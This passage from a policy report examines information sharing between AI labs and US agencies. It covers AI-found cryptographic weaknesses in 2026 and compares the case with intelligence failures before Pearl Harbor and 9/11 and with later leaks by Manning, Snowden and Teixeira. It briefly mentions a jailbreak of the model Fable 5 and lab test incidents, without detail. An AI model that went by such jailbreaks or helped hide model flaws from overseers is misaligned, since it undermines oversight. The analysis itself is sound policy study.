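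The specific findings stayed secret for months, but outsiders could see where the mathematics was heading. In October, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some leading cryptographers were already worried about what further advances might uncover.

OpenAI also restricted the subject internally. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. OpenAI also adopted a basic rule of government secrecy for any such work, which was to be strictly "need-to-know", according to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026).

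The public learned about all this within a week:

- **Monday, November 30:** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The news of Chen's instruction came out the same evening.
- **Wednesday, December 2:** The NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
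- **Thursday, December 3:** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked for the pause.
- **Saturday, December 5:** OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement, and the White House circulated it together with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
- **Sunday, December 6:** Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider restrictions on this research.

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during these days. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the messages were so mixed that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. The paper's title comes from a US official, who also said that people did not need to hoard food.

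Part of the confusion came from what the NSA left out. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency did not name the companies or the vulnerable algorithms, or say whether the companies' disclosures went beyond what was already public. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports only that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

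Leaving out the algorithms may have harmed defenders fairly little, since the NSA was advising them to move to post-quantum encryption anyway. The agency also told owners of national security systems to list their vulnerable algorithms and make sure they could replace them quickly. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that these systems already faced a January 1 deadline under the agency's encryption standards.

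Failing to separate two discoveries did more harm. On Monday, people read that AI had found an attack on the new encryption. On Wednesday, the NSA told them to move to that encryption quickly because of something else AI had found. Anyone who assumed that both announcements were about the same weakness could reasonably have concluded that the advice made no sense. The labs did not say until Saturday that the findings were unrelated and that the post-quantum standards did not share the newly found weaknesses.

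The value of the months of secrecy is harder to judge. A company can patch most software flaws, so it makes sense to keep a flaw quiet until the patch is ready. But fixing a mathematical weakness in encryption means replacing the encryption, which can take years, and organisations that haven't been warned lose time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so messages sent during the months of secrecy may also be at risk.

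Foreign researchers learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. VandeHei considers the government's handling of the matter smart and proactive, and reports that the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected. But the December 2 warning was vague enough that the agency could probably have issued something similar earlier without revealing much about the method. It might then have had time to agree on the wording with the labs before rumours started to move markets.

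According to Reuters' sources, the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, is considering a requirement that it get the first look at any significant result in AI-backed code-breaking. The proposals would also require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The labs' statement is closer to Soghoian's view, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

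One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the American lead in this line of research. This assumes that Chinese labs are pursuing the same mathematics, which can't be inferred from either figure.

### Comparing the three cases

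| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Test incidents | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Researchers, reportedly by way of Amazon | Mainly the labs | The labs |
| Speed | Order three days after launch; controls lifted 18 days later | Summer incidents; federal demand for reports in October | First talks in summer; public warning in December |
| What stayed secret | The evidence behind the order | Whatever the labs left out of their accounts | The algorithms, the methods and the dates of discovery |
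| Facts shared between lab and government | Few at first | Mostly the lab's version | Enough to plan disclosures together |
| Effect on trust | Trust fell | The government asked for more, with no stated penalty | Public cooperation, with private frustration over the pause |

The government acted fastest when it had shared the least with the lab. Export law let it stop Fable 5 in an evening, but it then needed more than two weeks to reach an agreement with Anthropic. In the encryption case, the labs described their results to the agencies first. This prevented a public argument over whether the weaknesses were real, but it did not settle the argument over who should control the research.

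The encryption case is also some evidence against the fear that labs would show the government less after the Fable order. Anthropic still reported weaknesses in encryption, although the government had shut off its best models in June. But reporting them was unusually easy for the company. The weaknesses were in mathematics that everyone uses, so they did not reflect badly on Claude, and Anthropic needed the world to replace the vulnerable encryption. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in its own unreleased model has much more to lose by reporting it.

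Group size may explain some of the difference in secrecy. A few labs and two government bodies kept the encryption findings from leaking publicly for months, until late November, which suggests that a small group can protect a serious secret for a while. The lack of an earlier public leak is only weak evidence that the findings were safe, because foreign intelligence services do not announce what they have stolen.

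All three cases happened in one country, under one administration, within about half a year, and all involved Anthropic, so they can't show how a different government or a smaller lab would behave. There is also no way to know whether anyone would otherwise have used the Fable jailbreak in an attack, or whether a foreign lab would have found the same mathematical weaknesses anyway.

These cases may also be unrepresentative because they became public. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without saying so. Outsiders would probably never have heard about a case in which a lab and an agency quietly agreed on the facts and fixed the problem, or one in which the agency was wrong and the lab gave in.

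## How did compartments blind intelligence agencies before September 2001?

The encryption findings of 2026 suggest that a small group can keep a secret for months, but such a group may also leave out the people who would have understood the secret best. Two well-documented examples from American intelligence are Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. To protect this source, known as Magic, the Army and Navy showed the decoded texts only to a short list of people in Washington, including the President, three cabinet secretaries and a few senior officers. Couriers brought the texts in locked pouches, waited while each official read them and took them away, so most readers could not compare one week's messages with the last. The commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel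 and General Walter Short, were not on the list and did not receive a message, decoded in October 1941, in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of the failure, argues that Washington had plenty of evidence ("signals") but that it was buried in much more irrelevant or misleading material ("noise"). The book blames this more than secrecy. Tokyo was asking about other ports too, and its forces were visibly preparing to attack Southeast Asia. On this view, sending Kimmel every decoded message might mostly have given him more noise. Still, a question about the ships in his own harbour would probably have meant more to him than to anyone in Washington.

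### Mihdhar and Hazmi

The Joint Inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees named three hijackers who had come to the agencies' attention before September 11, all of whom were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The clearest case of one agency not knowing what another knew involves two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi.

In late 1999, the NSA learned that several suspected al-Qaeda members planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur, and told the CIA and the FBI. The CIA tracked Mihdhar to the meeting in January 2000 and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a valid American visa. FBI headquarters did not learn about the visa until late August 2001.

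An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit read the cables about Mihdhar's visa within hours and drafted a message to FBI headquarters and the New York office. That afternoon, a CIA officer added a note to hold the message for now, citing the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later, the same officer wrote in an internal cable that the CIA had passed Mihdhar's travel documents to the FBI. The following week, the agent asked the deputy chief whether to drop the message or rewrite it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) reports that the CIA could find no reply and that nobody could show the documents had ever reached the FBI. Those involved said they remembered nothing about the draft, so the reason for holding it remains unknown.

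Another CIA officer, on loan to FBI headquarters, did brief two FBI supervisors on the Malaysia meeting. In case the FBI later complained that it had not heard everything, he then emailed colleagues a record of exactly what he had told them, which did not mention the visa.

In March 2000, a cable informed the Bin Laden unit that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January. Several people opened it, but none acted. The officer who had been following the case had moved on to other work. By the end of May, Mihdhar and Hazmi were renting rooms in the home of an FBI informant.

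The two men became more important after al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000. In January 2001, a source shared by the CIA and FBI identified Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This connected Mihdhar to the attack, but the FBI agent working with the source did not speak the source's language, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that FBI investigators could not read. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes this as a gap that arose despite goodwill on both sides.

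On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to the New York agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked why the men had been under surveillance. The analyst had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, which the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, and she had not asked for it.

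A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

In August, a second FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, finally put the travel records together during a review that a CIA official had asked her to do in her free time. The request to find Mihdhar reached the New York office on August 28. It was marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search, but headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The search went to one agent, who had never handled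 a counterterrorism lead. On September 11, that agent asked the Los Angeles office for help.

### The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case

Secrecy explains much less about how the FBI handled its two warnings about flight training. In July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote in a memo that Bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to consider contacting the schools, consulting other intelligence agencies and checking students' visas. He addressed the memo to eight colleagues, but only three appear to have read it before the attacks, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

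One of the three, an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit at headquarters, thought the memo belonged with the FBI's own Bin Laden unit. After a colleague in that unit agreed to look into it, she closed the task on August 7 with the note "no action at this time". The colleague stuck a list of next steps to her copy but never returned to it, because she was also dealing with several threats of imminent attack. The Bin Laden unit's only research analyst had left in early July, and the FBI had not replaced her. In New York, the one agent who read the memo thought its theory was wrong.

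The Radical Fundamentalist Unit was soon handling the other warning. On August 15, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, and the agents wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters thought they had too little evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant. The agents could instead seek a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law that requires evidence that the target works for a foreign power, which can be a terrorist group. France linked Moussaoui to a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters did not consider that enough.

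Better evidence about Moussaoui was available before the attacks. Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, was already cooperating with investigators, but the FBI learned only after the attacks that he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. Britain received a request for help on August 21 and treated it as one terrorism inquiry among many. After the attacks it treated the case as urgent, and by September 13 it had intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp.

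The Moussaoui case had circulated widely within the US government. CIA director George Tenet heard about it on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and didn't raise it with the FBI or the White House. On September 4, the FBI sent a summary to six agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. FBI headquarters would not let the Minneapolis office send the FAA the agent's fuller report, so his supervisor had him visit the local FAA office to supply the missing details. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the FAA did anything with the information.

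### The wall

The rule that supposedly kept the *Cole* investigator out of the search for Mihdhar was part of what officials called "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. Courts allowed FISA surveillance only if its primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. If prosecutors appeared to be directing the surveillance, judges could refuse to renew it or exclude the evidence from a trial.

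In July 1995, the Attorney General issued rules to prevent this. *Procedures for Contacts Between the FBI and the Criminal Division* (Reno, 1995) required the FBI to tell Justice Department prosecutors when an intelligence investigation reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. The prosecutors could advise the FBI on how to keep a prosecution possible but could not direct the surveillance. Grewe (2004) points out in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, that these rules covered only intelligence the FBI itself had gathered. They didn't restrict what the CIA or NSA could share, or what one FBI agent could tell another.

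In practice, the FBI shared much less with prosecutors than the rules required. The Justice Department's intelligence policy office, which took surveillance requests to the FISA court, had wanted to decide when the FBI could talk to prosecutors. The 1995 procedures denied it that power, but the FBI kept asking the office for permission anyway, and the office usually advised against contact. In 1996, officials drafted a memo for the Attorney General to correct this misreading of the procedures but apparently never issued it. The following year, a working group decided there was little point in repeating the rules with a note that the Attorney General "really" meant them this time.

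One internal review found that FBI officials treated prosecutors as "radioactive" in any case where they hoped to use FISA surveillance. GAO's *FBI Intelligence Investigations*, a July 2001 report by Congress's auditors, found that fear of how a court might rule was still limiting contact between the FBI and prosecutors. By then, the FISA court had also begun requiring its approval before anyone passed FISA material to criminal investigators. It imposed this rule after the Justice Department admitted in 2000 to errors in about 100 surveillance applications, many of which described separate teams for intelligence and criminal work when the same agents had done both.

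After the attacks, Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed the July 1995 procedures and an earlier memo for the failures of 2001. The memo, *Instructions on Separation of Certain Foreign Counterintelligence and Criminal Investigations* (Gorelick, 1995), covered only particular New York terrorism cases. Grewe shows that neither document governed the search for Mihdhar. The facts about him came from the NSA, the CIA and visa and immigration records, and by late August the NSA had approved sharing its reports with criminal agents. The FBI analyst who obtained this approval did not tell the *Cole* investigator. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General gives the wall a larger role, but it counts people's beliefs about what the wall required as part of the wall. On either account, the investigator could lawfully have joined the search.

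### How the barriers worked

Legal barriers explain only part of the failure. FISA did stop the FBI from searching Moussaoui's laptop without evidence of a foreign connection, but no law stopped the CIA from telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. Behind the wall was a fear that the government would lose a surveillance order or a conviction if information was shared. That fear has no close equivalent between labs and agencies, because labs do not prosecute people. Export controls and classification law are closer equivalents, since they can make it illegal for a lab or an agency to share details the other needs.

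Misread rules also did damage in Minneapolis, where agents thought they needed the intelligence policy office's permission to approach local prosecutors. The rules required permission from the department's Criminal Division. Headquarters did not correct the agents and asked neither office for permission. After headquarters gave up on a FISA warrant, going back to the prosecutors could no longer endanger one, but nobody thought of it. A lab's lawyers could similarly misread the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, treating its limits on information from other members as a ban on telling an agency what the lab itself had found.

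Originator control spread because broad restrictions were easier to apply than precise ones. In December 1999, the Attorney General required a warning label on reports from the surveillance of three people overseas. The NSA found it too complicated to identify which reports needed the label, so it labelled everything related to Bin Laden. About a year later, it restricted all its counterterrorism reports. The agency defended this by saying that checking each report would have delayed them all. The reports on Mihdhar did not need the original label. An agency could similarly restrict every warning it sends to labs as tightly as its most sensitive ones, leaving engineers unable to act on warnings that did not need those restrictions.

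Incompatible systems limited what people could find even when they looked. Before the June meeting, the FBI analyst searched a shared intelligence database and found the NSA's reports, but the CIA had not released its reports on Mihdhar's visa there. The FBI's own case system did not notify people of documents addressed to them, so most recipients of Williams's memo could miss it. A lab and an agency are even more separated, because neither can search the other's records and each depends on what the other decides to send.

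Often, nobody was responsible for asking what another agency knew. The NSA's database already held information identifying the "Nawaf" of the Malaysia meeting as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but the agency said nobody had asked it to look. The FBI had several employees in the CIA's Bin Laden unit, but one said he had never received instructions about his duties. One FBI supervisor there tried to read every cable and found there were too many, and his successor did not think reading them all was his job. A lab and an agency could fail in the same way if each appointed a contact but neither contact was responsible for asking what the other side knew about a new model.

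The penalties for sharing information were much clearer than those for withholding it. The FBI's deputy director had warned agents that contacting prosecutors without the intelligence policy office's permission was a "career stopper". From late 2000, FBI staff had to sign a form acknowledging the limits on sharing before they could see FISA material, and some called it "a contempt letter". In March 2001, the FISA court barred an FBI supervisor from submitting applications because of errors in earlier ones. None of the reviews describes a comparable threat against someone who withheld useful information. A lab employee or an intelligence official who shares too much with the other side could likewise lose a job or a clearance.

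### Was secrecy the main cause?

Some scholars would put the main blame on something other than compartments. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the leaders who use intelligence usually make the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures, while analysts make them less often and collectors seldom do. He thought some failures were inevitable because warnings are ambiguous, and that reorganising agencies could create new problems. Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind* (2007), blamed the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War. She counted 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot and traced them to the agencies' structures, cultures and incentives more than to individual mistakes.

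The President's daily briefs contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Laden between January 20 and September 10, 2001, so senior officials knew about the general threat. But foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas, while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorist cells already inside the country. The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets.

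The Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight* adds that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not drawn up a list of signs of an attack using aircraft, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. Because there was no such list, the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest raised no alarm. The FBI was also short of analysts, and its counterterrorism chief told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 on the Bin Laden threat instead of two.

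Secrecy made the shortage of analysis worse. On July 5, 2001, the White House arranged for the CIA to brief domestic agencies on the al-Qaeda threat. Those present understood that they could tell their superiors but not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could pass on but never received one. The briefing concerned overseas threats and contained few specifics, so it is hard to say what field offices would have done with it.

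Secrecy explains the failure to find Mihdhar and Hazmi much better than it explains the other two cases. But the critics' explanations also apply to that failure, because people at the CIA had the important cables and did not see what they meant. The official who reread them in May 2001 was thinking about where in Southeast Asia al-Qaeda might strike next. The *Cole* investigators were looking for particular people, and a suspect with an American visa would have interested them immediately. Whether a cable is a signal or noise, in Wohlstetter's terms, therefore depends partly on who reads it. Restricting the cables made a correct reading less likely, but sending them to everyone would have added to the volume of material that FBI analysts were already struggling with.

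It is harder to know whether finding the two men would have stopped the attacks. Many FBI witnesses told the Commission that agents could only have followed them onto the planes. The Commission disagreed, noting that the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case. Although the men had used their real names in the United States, the Commission thought investigators starting in late August would still have needed luck to find them in time. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found neither a "single point of failure" nor a "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

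All these reviews also had the advantage of hindsight. Investigators began with the hijackers' names and worked back to the cables that mentioned them, without measuring how many other suspicious travellers in the files turned out to be harmless. The reviews therefore provide strong evidence of where the information stopped, but much weaker evidence of how easily a busy analyst with full access would have recognised its importance.

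## What did the reforms after 2001 change, and did wider access cause leaks?

Between 2001 and 2009, Congress, the courts and the intelligence agencies removed most of the formal barriers to sharing intelligence about terrorism, and many more analysts could see much more information. An attempted bombing in 2009 showed that analysts could still miss a plot when most of the evidence was available to them. From 2010, a series of large leaks raised the question of whether access had become too wide.

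### Removing the wall

The USA Patriot Act of October 2001 allowed surveillance under FISA when foreign intelligence was a "significant purpose" of it, even if not the primary one. Agents therefore no longer had to limit their contact with prosecutors to protect a FISA order. The Act also let criminal investigators share foreign intelligence obtained through wiretaps and grand juries.

The FISA court tried to keep part of the wall, ruling in May 2002 that prosecutors must not direct the surveillance. The government appealed, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review overturned the order in *In re: Sealed Case* (2002), the first decision on such an appeal since Congress passed FISA. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges held that FISA had never required the government to show that prosecution was not its primary purpose, and that the new test was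 constitutional. On that reading, the FBI and the Justice Department had for years followed a restriction that was not in the law.

In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the 9/11 Commission thought removing the wall had created "new opportunities for cooperative action within the FBI". But the wall had never applied to the CIA's cables about Mihdhar's visa.

### New bodies and new duties

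Lifting restrictions did not oblige anyone to share information, so the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence, who had the main responsibility for giving all the agencies "maximum availability of and access to" intelligence. The director could set common security and computing standards, and had to establish procedures for resolving conflicts between sharing information and protecting sources. The Act also established the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) as the main organisation for analysing all the government's information on terrorism. Its analysts could use both intelligence and law enforcement databases.

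According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011), terrorism put particular strain on the need-to-know rule because analysts have to piece together visa applications, flight manifests, conversations with known terrorists and attempts to buy restricted materials. Whoever holds one of these can't tell which other analyst will need it. For this reason, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) concluded in 2005 that a rigid need-to-know rule was incompatible with a computer network. It wanted authorised users to see whatever was broadly available at their clearance level, subject to privacy rules. But its *Information sharing* (2005) also stressed the new director's duty to protect sources. It called for sharing based on "risk management" and found that the agencies mostly lacked the structures for it.

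The 2004 Act also required the President to create an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules and technical standards for agencies, local governments and private firms. Its manager, Kshemendra Paul, compared his office's job to coordinating the specifications for a highway while others poured the concrete. The office did not control what agencies shared, and in 2008 it had only 11 officials and 31 contractors. GAO criticised the programme that year because it still had not clearly defined the results it was meant to achieve.

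Intelligence Community Directive 501, issued in January 2009, told agencies to treat intelligence as a national asset that they had a "responsibility to provide". It also gave analysts a duty to discover and request information relevant to their work, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Information Sharing and Audit Data*. These duties addressed two failures of 2001, when the CIA did not volunteer what it knew and nobody asked the NSA to look.

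The reforms widened access partly by separating discovery (learning that a report exists) from retrieval (reading it). *Improving Protection While Expanding Access*, an official progress report, describes a Library of National Intelligence with more than three million finished reports. Analysts could search it once instead of visiting more than 50 websites, and the system kept audit records of its use.

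An analyst who found a report but couldn't open it could ask for it in writing, under a procedure set out in ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009). The agency holding the report had to accept the analyst's account of their work as proof of need to know, unless it had specific information to the contrary. If it refused, it had ten business days to explain why in writing, either by giving specific facts showing that the risk significantly outweighed the analyst's need or by identifying a legal restriction. Review boards from the two agencies then tried to settle the dispute. Their members normally had clearance to see everything, including reports hidden from ordinary searches. If the boards couldn't agree, the Director of National Intelligence decided.

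The procedure put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted to withhold a report, but its deadlines allowed 40 business days, or eight weeks, before a dispute reached the director, who had no deadline. Analysts could ask for a faster review in urgent cases. The directive applied only to intelligence agencies, so a company that needed the same report had no right to request it.

### How well did the reforms work?

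GAO (2005) added terrorism information sharing to its list of high-risk government activities in January 2005. GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* describes the "formidable challenges" the government faced in analysing such information and passing it on in a timely, accurate and useful way. GAO (2017) removed the subject from the list 12 years later, in February 2017, after the government had completed nine action items that dealt with the original concerns, although GAO warned that some risk remained. Completing these items shows that agencies had built the necessary procedures and systems, but it is weaker evidence that analysts had become better at spotting plots.

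Officials credit sharing with several successes, including the arrest of Najibullah Zazi in 2009 before he could bomb the New York subway. The Congressional Research Service also describes failures, such as the shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009, when Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people. The FBI had seen his messages to the subject of a terrorism investigation but could not easily link the early ones to the later ones. A Senate inquiry found that people on loan to the FBI's terrorism task forces often lacked access to the databases they needed, even when they were leading investigations for the FBI.

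### The Christmas Day bomber

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the attack.

Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Several agencies had also collected fragments about the Yemeni group's plans and about a man they later believed was Abdulmutallab. A White House review the following month (2010) concluded that analysts at the CIA and NCTC had access to all this information but never put it together. It found that a lack of information sharing did not appear to have contributed to this failure.

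The embassy's warning put Abdulmutallab's name in a general database of suspected terrorists. The officials responsible for the No Fly list thought they had too little evidence to add him. They could have searched other databases for more, but NCTC usually processed the names it received without further research. A misspelling of his name initially led the State Department to believe he had no valid visa. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center also searched for his name, but too narrowly to find the key reports.

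The White House was reviewing its own agencies, and its diagnosis let it conclude that they did not need reorganising. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identified 14 points of failure, some of which did involve sharing. The CIA did not circulate one important report until after the attack. An FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile had the wrong settings.

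Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, wrote separately that some of the errors resembled those before September 11. But they agreed that the CIA and NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports. Wider circulation would have given more people a chance to make the connection, but these two agencies had already failed to make it.

The government had given the CIA and NCTC overlapping jobs so that each could catch what the other missed, but neither took responsibility for following this threat to the end. NCTC told the committee that no one organisation bore "the entire burden" of connecting the dots. Its daily reports covered only the most serious threats, and analysts were concentrating on possible attacks inside Yemen. The reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others. A lab that sent a worrying test result to several agencies could face the same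 problem if each agency filed it and assumed that another was investigating.

### Manning and the shared network

Within weeks of the failed bombing, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, began copying classified files for WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. According to the Justice Department, she downloaded four nearly complete databases between January and May 2010, containing about 90,000 reports from the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 from the war in Iraq, 800 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and 250,000 diplomatic cables.

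Manning used SIPRNet, a network that the Defense Department created in the mid-1990s as a kind of internet for information classified up to Secret. Two department officials told the Senate that the network had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users at about 2,000 locations (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). They blamed the leak partly on the large amount of data that had few or no access controls.

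The diplomatic cables were on SIPRNet because of the effort to share more information after 2001. The State Department started its programme for putting them there in 2003 to provide information "for the war fighter", according to testimony reported by Courthouse News. Diplomats tagged the cables that could go outside the department. A State Department official confirmed that the leaked cables came from this tagged set, in a hearing recorded in Alexa O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Article 39(a) Session, 06/07/12*. The tags determined which cables entered the database but did not limit how many one person could copy.

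The database also lacked features to detect unauthorised downloading, according to Federal News Network's *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaks* (2011). The military learned of Manning's downloads only because she described them in an online chat to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her (The Washington Times, 2010). Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the 2004 Act, was astonished by the lack of controls. In *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks* (2011), she pointed out that her credit card company could spot unusual charges almost instantly, and that a 2007 law had already required intelligence agencies to install some auditing tools.

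Two-thirds of the files, including all the war reports, belonged to the military. An Army analyst might well have had access to many of these without the reforms after 2001. The reforms explain the leak of the cables much better than the leak of the military files.

### Tightening access after WikiLeaks

In November 2010, the State Department cut SIPRNet users off from its cable database. Kennedy (2011), the department's under secretary for management, told the Senate in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* that the database remained available on a more restricted intelligence network. The department also continued to automatically send more than 65 agencies cables on subjects each had requested. It was considering an index that would let cleared staff search subject lines without seeing the full text, much as Directive 501 separates discovery from retrieval.

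The Defense Department stopped about 88% of its SIPRNet computers from copying files to discs and memory sticks. The rest could still do so under strict controls, such as requiring two people to be present. The department also planned to give all 500,000 users smart cards so it could tell who was opening which files. Takai and Ferguson warned that limiting access by job would only partly solve the problem. It could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but an intelligence analyst, such as Manning, would still need enormous amounts of data.

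In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency using classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme to detect and deter misuse of secrets by its own staff. The order made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards on the networks. A task force led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had to write standards for the programmes. The minimum standards, issued in November 2012, required agencies to train staff and monitor their activity on classified systems.

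### Snowden and Teixeira

In July 2012, nine months after the order, Edward Snowden began downloading files in bulk from the NSA's own networks. He was a contractor in Hawaii who maintained the agency's computers as a system administrator. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. The committee found that he had used his administrator's access to search colleagues' personal drives and had obtained some of their security credentials by misleading them. News organisations began publishing the documents in June 2013, after he had left the country.

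The committee's account is openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his co-workers. The committee's figure counts the documents he took, not those he gave to others, and he denies sharing the whole collection with anyone. But an administrator could almost certainly take far more than his work required without anyone stopping him. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site.

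Snowden's access came from his job as a system administrator and had little to do with the rules on sharing intelligence. Administrators maintain the computers that hold secrets, and they can often open files they have no need to read. The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators at the time, and its director, Keith Alexander, announced plans to replace about 90% of them with automation. Three years later, according to the House Intelligence Committee, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency still had not effectively put its new security measures in place.

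Jack Teixeira also worked in computer support, for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From early 2022, he copied passages from classified reports for people on Discord, a chat service, and later posted photographs of documents. The Washington Times (2023) reports that prosecutors accused him of sharing more than 40 images. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, over a year after he began.

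Unlike Snowden's colleagues, Teixeira's had seen warning signs. His unit failed to act properly on at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Benjamin's (2023) *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* explains that the inspector general mainly blamed the unit's poor security culture and colleagues who deliberately did not report their concerns. Some feared that security officials would overreact. Prompt reporting could have shortened the leak by "several months", according to the findings quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*.

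The inspector general also criticised the unit for giving support staff classified briefings to help them understand its mission. The briefings contained more sensitive intelligence than the staff needed, which made it harder for colleagues to question why someone like Teixeira was reading such material. The Air Force took action against 15 people, including the wing's commander.

### Ames and Hanssen

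Two of the most damaging spies in American history began spying under the older, tighter rules. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, started selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. That June, he carried several pounds of documents out of CIA headquarters and gave a Soviet diplomat the names of nearly all the Soviet sources he knew about. The Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report linked his spying to the loss of more than 100 operations and the execution of ten sources. He passed two polygraph tests before the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

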